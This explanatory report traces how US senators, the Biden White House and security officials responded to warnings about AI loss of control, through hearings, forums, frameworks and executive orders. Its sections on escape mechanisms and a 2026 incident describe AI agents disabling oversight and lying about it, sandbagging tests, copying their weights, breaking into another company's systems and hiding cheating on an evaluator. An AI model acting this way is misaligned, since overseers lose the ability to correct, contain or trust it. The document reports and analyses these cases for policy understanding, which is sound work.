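# How national security officials and legislators have responded to warnings that AI could escape human control

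## What are officials being warned about?

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about something similar in the mid-twentieth century. It became an issue for governments in 2023, when prominent researchers and the heads of leading AI companies began to warn publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Legislators, ministers, security officials and diplomats in Washington, London, Beijing and at the United Nations have since responded in ways that range from passing new laws to openly dismissing the warning.

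The definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is the second edition of a scientific review that governments launched at a summit in Britain in 2023, and it is the closest thing they have to a shared account of the subject. More than 100 experts worked on it. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The outcomes under discussion go as far as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and experts disagree sharply about how likely any of them is.

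Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. They separately discuss passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually erodes, even though no AI system resists it.

Other bodies define loss of control more broadly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly in 2025, applies the term in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) wherever people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents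 this wording alongside the definition from the first Safety Report.

Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a test environment on Monday and engineers delete the last copy on Wednesday. The UN panel's wording would count those two days as a loss of control, but the Safety Report's would not, because the engineers regained control at tolerable cost. Two officials who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened or is still hypothetical.

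*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a search for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could apply. The search found no consensus in the AI literature, and nothing in defence, aviation or nuclear practice that would transfer cleanly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) attributes the problem to writers who discuss losing control at length without first explaining what control is. Chin ties control to the "setting and getting of goals". By this account, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most fields, and the potential for this has existed for a long time. That may be right as philosophy, but it makes the term cover many cases that would not concern national security officials.

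### What the warning is often confused with

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with a pathogen, for example, is doing what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues classify this as "malicious use" and loss of control as a malfunction. A company can limit misuse by screening customers, refusing dangerous requests and guarding its models against theft, but these measures do little when the danger comes from the system's own behaviour. The two risks can overlap, since somebody might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of human restrictions.

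Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control, because both would be unintended. AI systems invent facts and write faulty code every day. Bengio and colleagues distinguish loss of control by sophisticated behaviour that defeats oversight and by how hard it is to recover. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, but a lawyer who checks the citation can correct the error.

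In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saw the incident as a warning about loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, saw it as a failure of corporate oversight, and they objected that talk of an alignment problem turns a matter of company liability into a technical mystery. They disagree with the panel less than their title suggests, because the panel also held that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity. But it argued that better security would not fix a second problem, which is that some training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

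Officials also confuse the warning with concerns about losing human control over weapons. The weapons debate is about whether a machine may select and fire on a target without a person's approval. A commander who lets a drone do so has given up control on purpose, and the drone may work exactly as its designers intended. Requiring a person's approval to fire would not stop an AI agent that escapes from a company's servers. The General Assembly separated the two subjects when it set up its scientific panel, which covers only the non-military domain. The subjects do overlap, because an AI system that escaped human control would do more damage if it were already connected to weapons.

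### How a system could escape control

The usual account of how AI could escape human control starts with misalignment, an AI system's tendency to pursue goals or behave in ways its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and reward outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so what the model learns can differ from what they meant to teach.

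Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce unintended behavior in AI systems. First, the training can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, AI systems were trained on human evaluators' feedback, which rewarded persuasive answers. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the training rewards the right thing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and during training both goals had led to the same behavior.

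A misaligned system is a nuisance or a hazard long before it is beyond control. For that, three things have to coincide.

To escape human control, an AI system would need to be able to hide its actions from monitors, carry out long plans in a changing environment, and keep running when people tried to shut it down. By the end of 2025, laboratory studies had found partial versions of these abilities. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when questioned. Others scored lower than usual on tests after being told that a high score would bring restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

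The system also needs a tendency to use those capabilities against the people in charge, which is a form of misalignment. This is the hardest of the three conditions to measure, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. Bengio and colleagues define every relevant capability, including deception, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so the warning does not depend on a theory of machine consciousness.

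Finally, the AI needs an opportunity, which people provide. This depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to a cloud-computing account, for example, has many more ways to acquire new computers than a customer-service chatbot does. Governments and companies can decide directly what access and permissions to grant, so opportunity is the easiest of the three requirements for legislators to regulate. However, commercial and strategic pressures encourage granting more access and more permissions.

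In early 2026 the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. The OpenAI incident soon cast doubt on that judgment. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel's page on the incident, reports that between May and July the agents got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps. Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Engineers stopped the agents, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control. The panel gives no probability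 or date for anything worse.

### Who carried the warning to governments

Two short texts were the main warnings in 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a non-profit organisation, listed Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

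The signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people, and then asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Their requests were just as varied: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A legislator worried only about fake images or unemployment could agree with some of this and ignore the rest.

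The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. So did the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

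Company heads had now signed a statement that their industry's product might contribute to human extinction, which was hard for officials to ignore. But the statement does not explain how this might happen. It could apply equally to an AI system that escapes its makers' control or a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. It also makes no request specific enough for anyone to estimate its cost. The March signatories had named loss of control and asked for a halt, whereas a minister could fully endorse the May statement without changing anything.

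The 2023 signatories had posed a question about the future, but *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described recent cases of AI agents escaping containment, launching cyberattacks and altering their answers to hide cheating.

### Two ways of seeing AI

How officials interpret the warning depends partly on how they think of AI. Those who see advanced AI as a decisive strategic weapon believe a state must obtain it before its rivals do. They consider delay itself dangerous because an adversary may use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

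People who see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, expect its benefits and harms to come from wide use across the economy. They care most about how quickly firms, hospitals and schools adopt it, and they tend to look for harm in particular uses.

The May statement's comparison with nuclear war could lead readers to favor either cooperation or competition. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used the nuclear precedent to argue for international cooperation, but an official who hears "nuclear" may think first of getting the bomb before the other side. Loss of control fits awkwardly with comparisons of AI to either a weapon or electricity, since neither works against its owner or evades its operator. Officials who hold either view can still believe the warning, but they first have to add the possibility that AI could do these things.

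### Hearing, repeating, believing and acting

An official's response can go through four stages. Officials hear the warning when someone presents it to them in a letter, briefing or committee hearing. They repeat it when they state it in public. They believe it when they think loss of control is likely or bad enough to affect their decisions, and they act when they use their office to reduce the risk.

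Officials can repeat the warning without believing it. For example, a deputy minister might open a technology conference by saying that AI could one day escape human control, because an adviser found the line in a briefing paper and thought it would make the speech sound serious. The deputy minister considers the idea science fiction and soon forgets it.

A speech doesn't reliably show whether an official is worried about losing control of AI, because a speaker with little concern can sound the same as one who is deeply worried. Better evidence is an official act that gives up money, speed, advantage or political support. Even this needs careful interpretation, because concern and action don't always go together. A legislator may vote for mandatory testing of AI models out of concern about bioweapons, or because voters distrust technology companies, without considering loss of control at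 all. A security official may fully believe the warning and still do nothing, having concluded that a rival state would continue anyway.

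## How did the US Congress receive the warning in 2023 and 2024?

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of hearings intended "to write the rules of AI". The open letter asking for a pause had appeared eight weeks earlier, and the statement on extinction followed two weeks later. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Thirteen senators came to hear Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising the AI industry's methods.

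### The hearing of May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a fake recording of his voice and said that his biggest nightmare was perhaps the loss of huge numbers of jobs. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he read Altman his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

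A senator quoted Altman's warning about human extinction to him and took it to be about unemployment. This reading makes little sense, because even severe unemployment would not end the species. But Altman went along with it, talking about how work would change and asking the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus objected, telling the subcommittee that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Given a second chance, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he named none of them and did not explain his warning.

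The clearest mention of loss of control came in reply to a question about dangerous people. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us". Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and safety tests, including a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape to outside computers. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia later asked which capabilities should bring a model under the law, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people and the ability to help create biological agents, but did not mention self-replication.

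Senators spent most of the nearly three-hour hearing on other subjects, including election disinformation, songs in the style of Garth Brooks, local newspapers, children's safety and Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether a drone could choose its own target. Senators repeatedly compared AI with social media, which Congress had failed to regulate, and they did not want to repeat that failure. The comparison gave them a reason to act early, but it also led them to focus on harms they already knew.

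Montgomery's advice would have steered them further that way. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, as one would expect from somebody who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology. Such rules can work well for hiring or credit decisions, but they barely cover a model that escapes from its developer's servers before anyone has put it to use.

Towards the end Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate but asked for time on more capable systems too. Blumenthal, who had spoken to Altman privately, agreed that the danger "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Hawley then read out his list of AI's possible harms: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but turned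 to the pause letter without waiting for an answer.

Nobody at the hearing fully defended the pause. Marcus had signed the letter calling for it, but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to hold back mass deployment rather than research. Altman preferred safety standards to a fixed number of months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal warned that adversaries would keep developing AI, and Cory Booker of New Jersey said, "Nobody's pausing." The participants discussed the pause for only a few minutes, although it was the most demanding request anyone had made of governments that spring.

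### The hearing of July 2023

The witnesses at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July were far more willing to talk about control. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Only five senators attended, on a day when many were travelling.

Blumenthal's view had changed considerably in ten weeks. He still saw job losses as a nightmare, but now as one of several. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he described the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and treated it as a danger that government should prepare for. He wanted an agency that would fund countermeasures as well as write rules, and gave the example of an AI system that resists being turned off.

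In his written testimony, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Stuart Russell asked how people can permanently keep power over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He told the senators that developers do not know what objectives large language models have. He asked for a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also wanted regulators to force unsafe systems off the market, because he thought a company facing a recall would have to learn how its product works.

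Bengio named "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the risks and distinguished it from malicious use. He asked governments to work on four things: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. He also asked for research into defences against "rogue AIs", because some people would ignore any regulation.

Amodei listed the threat from truly autonomous models as a long-term risk, but he spent his opening remarks on misuse, specifically the use of AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic had found that AI could already help with some of the steps, and he expected it to be able to fill in all the missing ones within two or three years. This was the most concrete danger any witness described, and it had the clearest timeline. Amodei also made a request that senators could act on, asking them to require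 new models to pass safety tests before release.

After these three statements, no senator in the first round of questions asked how an AI system might escape control. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley asked which corporations control AI and questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about deepfakes and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and described a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

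In the second round of questions, Blumenthal imagined an AI that decided "on its own" to make a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether countermeasures were possible. Bengio estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. Russell suggested redesigning computers so that they would run only programs they could prove safe. Hawley then turned to Taiwan's chip factories and to Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for ChatGPT for as little as $1.46 an hour. Blumenthal returned to the subject of control, asking about "safety brakes", Microsoft's name for a requirement that people be able to shut an AI system down. Amodei endorsed them, and all three witnesses supported mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

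Accounts of the hearing emphasized very different topics. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk, said that "a surprising amount" of the hearing had dealt with that risk. The senators' offices highlighted other subjects. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, begins with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, highlights Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving overseas. Blumenthal had clearly understood the warning by July and kept raising it, but there is much less sign that his colleagues had understood it.

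### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. He, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich held nine private "Insight Forums" for more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported hopes that the forums would help lead to significant legislation in 2024.

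The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the work of preventing misalignment. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside one hour for long-term risks and one for solutions. He raised the prospect of a superintelligent "digital god", and of AI systems interacting with each other under less and less supervision. He also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. He asked his guests to stop comparing AI with electricity, which he considered more benign, or with nuclear power, which he considered more dangerous than most applications of AI.

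The guests disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies this danger, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. He also told the forum that the government's playbook of the past fifty years would not work. The computer scientist and investor Andrew Ng disagreed, and in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) he called AI a general-purpose technology surrounded by "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". Hodan Omaar, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave senators a reason to discount the warning without examining it. She argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that people often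 claim, after a technological breakthrough, that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control.

Omaar's history is a fair reason for caution but not for dismissal, because the dispute was about whether AI would stay as passive as earlier inventions. Senators who could not judge this themselves were also hearing from a wide mix of people. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists Bengio, Russell and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside the head of a robot maker and a venture capitalist. Because the forum was private, the statements show what the guests came to argue but not what the senators thought of it.

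In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that alignment research "is key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. Few American politicians of his rank had said anything so specific. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that he also told reporters the panelists had been calmer than many experts were in public. At the ninth forum, held the same day on national security, Schumer called for robust investment in the defence AI industry so that America would keep its lead (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, 2023).

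### Three proposals

Senators produced three main plans for dealing with the most serious risks. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for licensing AI companies. In April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. Schumer's group, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published its roadmap in May 2024.

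| | Blumenthal and Hawley | Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Senate roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Models above a very high computing threshold that are general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering | No fixed category; committees should consider rules based on capabilities |
| Before release | Developers need a licence and must manage risks | Developers notify the government before training and need a licence before release | Committees should work out when to require testing |
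| Who enforces? | An independent oversight body | A new or existing agency, or a body drawn from several | Left to committees |
| Main dangers | Privacy violations, deepfakes, harm to children, technology reaching adversaries | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Many, from lost jobs to bioweapons |
| A system acting against its developer | No specific clause | No specific clause | No specific clause; committees should study the risks of artificial general intelligence |

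Blumenthal and Hawley's framework came closest to covering loss of control, mainly because its licensing requirement was so broad. It would have applied to "sophisticated general purpose AI models", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), regardless of their use. A determined regulator could have refused a licence to a model that tried to copy itself, but nothing in the framework required the regulator to check for that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five pillars as licensing, legal accountability, national security and competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The harms listed in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, include privacy violations and deepfakes. No clause specifically addressed Blumenthal's worry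 about a machine that resists being turned off.

The framework from Romney and his colleagues was the strictest about the most powerful models, and also the narrowest. It required safeguards against four kinds of weapon or attack, and focused mainly on what terrorists or hostile states might do with AI. A model that broke into computers on its own initiative might have counted as a cyber threat, but a model that deceived its developers about its goals could have met the framework's standards if it refused to help anyone build a weapon.

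The roadmap had the most direct link to the December forum but included little of that discussion. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", but its list of the forums renames the eighth "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", and its recommendations do not mention alignment research, which Schumer had called key five months earlier. The research topics it proposed funding included explainability and security, which might help indirectly. Its largest commitment was to innovation, with at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending as soon as possible.

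The roadmap comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. The working group asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. The request was reasonable in 2024, but it did not commit anyone to any action.

### Why none became law

None of the three plans was a bill. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. He and Hawley did not turn the framework into a comprehensive bill before that Congress ended. Romney's group introduced a bill only in December 2024, with about two weeks of the session left and Romney about to retire. The roadmap left the work to the Senate's committees, on the grounds that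 AI fell within no single committee's jurisdiction, and most of its requests were to "consider" or "explore" an issue.

The senators also disagreed about how to regulate AI. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman and Marcus had supported a licensing agency and Montgomery had resisted one. Hawley, who later co-wrote the licensing framework, said there that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Even supporters of an agency worried about China. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with one, Altman first answered that it might slow American companies and let a rival get ahead.

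Outside pressure for a law weakened as well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 let the administration act without Congress, and by 2025 Altman was urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later hearing.

Some senators probably ignored loss of control because they thought it was science fiction, but disbelief does not fully explain their inaction. The same Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law or the Kids Online Safety Act, even though senators of both parties had no doubt that the harms those bills addressed were real. Hawley complained in July 2023 that there was endless talk about Big Tech and "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on the Senate floor. Congress could not legislate on dangers its members had watched unfold for a decade, so it was unlikely to start with one that most of them had only just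 heard of.

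## What did the Biden administration's security officials do about it?

Between July 2023 and October 2024, President Biden's staff produced three documents that touch on AI systems escaping human control: a set of promises from AI companies, an executive order, and a memorandum to the national security agencies. None of them required action by Congress. Each mentions the danger in a line or two, usually in a list with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

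### The company commitments of July 2023

In the same month as the second Senate hearing, the companies committed to red-teaming, which means searching a system for flaws and dangerous abilities. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to pay particular attention to areas including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, and the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate". Altman had suggested a test for self-replication to senators two months earlier.

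The commitments were voluntary, and they did not specify what a company should do if it found that its model could copy itself. They covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The testing promise also applied only to major public releases, so a company did not have to test a model it kept in-house. That limit makes some sense for bioweapons, because a terrorist cannot get help from a model he cannot access, but much less for loss of control, because an AI system could escape before its developer releases it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while still under evaluation.

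### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which created a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". The category covered large, general-purpose models that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such risks. A model could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

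The last clause describes active loss of control fairly well, and it gave the danger the same legal standing as weapons of mass destruction. But it doesn't specify who is doing the evading, so it covers both a model that deceives its developers and a tool that helps a criminal hide from the police.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that people can easily train such safeguards away, often for a few hundred dollars.

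Loss of control is less prominent in the rest of the order's safety provisions. The list of AI's "most pressing security risks" names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Biden told the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, but did not mention deception or autonomy. The introduction states that "AI reflects the principles of the people who build it", a claim that people worried about misalignment doubt.

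The order mainly required companies to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect information from anyone developing a potential dual-use model. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, they also had to include the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation".

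Commerce could decide which models to cover. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 100 trillion trillion calculations. The order also required owners to report computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly that size, running continuously at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the training threshold. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

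This threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. But a company can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, while nobody can know in advance whether it will deceive its overseers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the White House set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. It set no lower threshold for models designed to act on their own.

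The reporting rules did not give the government power to stop anything. If a model had copied itself to an outside server during red-teaming, the company would have had to report this and describe its response, but it could still have released the model.

### The Gladstone report

One part of the State Department had asked for advice on these dangers before ChatGPT was released. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who ran a four-person company called Gladstone AI, had been briefing American officials since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was another department's responsibility. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, eventually took up the subject. In October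 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) gave loss of control as much prominence as the use of AI as a weapon. It defined loss of control as a failure in which a future AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This is stricter than the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which also counts cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly.

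They spent thirteen months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud-computing companies, AI safety organisations, and formal and informal contacts at the leading laboratories. Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that they also interviewed top AI executives and experts on weapons of mass destruction. Interviews like these can show what insiders fear, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, especially when some interviewees work on preventing one. TIME reported that many safety staff at the laboratories worried about the incentives driving their bosses.

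The recommendations went far beyond the executive order. Harris and colleagues wanted immediate safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, followed by a new regulator with licensing powers, legal liability for AI companies, and eventually an international agency to check compliance. They also proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above the level used for GPT-4. They wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Their example regime was meant to give governments time to react by making anyone starting from scratch need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4.

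Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the training ban without an outside shock. Existing policy imposed transparency requirements above certain computing thresholds, and he saw no sign of a move toward prohibition. He also asked whether a ban on open models would push their developers to Europe.

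In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the computer scientist David Bader found "a lot of hype" in Gladstone's report but also real threats, and thought its plan was good. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* looked at the report alongside the political activities of Mark Beall, its third author. Beall, a former Pentagon official, had left Gladstone to start a super PAC, a political fundraising group, to campaign for AI safety laws. His campaigning gave readers a reason to check the report's reasoning carefully, though it does not show that the reasoning was wrong.

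The report's first page carries a disclaimer that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. The department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to its list of risks. The contract shows that some officials were willing to spend a small sum, by government standards, on the report, but not that they believed its warning.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

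The executive order had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* puts its length at nearly 40 pages. Much of it aims to get the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use AI faster. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the country could otherwise lose ground to "strategic competitors". But it also defines AI safety to include protection against the "unintended behavior of AI models", and it ordered more specific tests for loss of control than the other two documents did.

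The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body inside the Commerce Department, was responsible for most of those tests. Within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, it was to test at least two frontier models before their release. It would check whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the creation of other models with these abilities. The last two tests bear directly on loss of control, because a system that can act alone and build its successors depends much less on people.

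The security agencies received narrower instructions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was to develop classified tests of how much AI could accelerate cyberattacks "if misused". Such tests measure what a hacker could do with a model, and would not show whether the model might start hacking on its own. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and to work with other agencies to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks. The memorandum's classified annex may contain further instructions, but the White House describes it as covering matters such as adversaries' use of AI.

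The institute also had to write guidance for developers on managing risks. The required topics included weapons, cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation, but not systems that deceive their developers or resist control.

The memorandum came too late for the Biden administration to carry out much of this. The NSA's deadline fell in February 2025 and the institute's in April, both after Biden left office.

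### How seriously did officials take misalignment?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, considered loss of control but gave it the lowest priority among AI issues. In a podcast interview from the summer of 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into security, economics, society and "existential" questions. He was concentrating on the first three, and found the fourth "just too imponderable at the moment".

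When the host, Nathan Labenz, said that he probably took the existential risks more seriously, Sullivan replied that he took them seriously too but felt less equipped to say what to do about them. He specifically said he was not trying to shrug off misalignment. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves into superintelligence within a few years, he sent it to many people and called experts to ask how accurate it was, and they disagreed. This suggests real concern, but *AI 2027* came out after he left the White House, so his reaction is weak evidence of what he believed in office.

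Sullivan argued that solving immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, would build the "muscles" needed for the harder ones. Labenz pointed out that this depends on having enough time. It also depends on which problems officials start with. Testing models before release and protecting them from theft would help with loss of control, but better unemployment insurance would not.

According to Labenz, Sullivan advised people worried about AI safety to describe their worst scenarios, and their plans for preventing them, in as much concrete detail as possible. This was fair advice, since the 2023 statement on extinction included little explanation.

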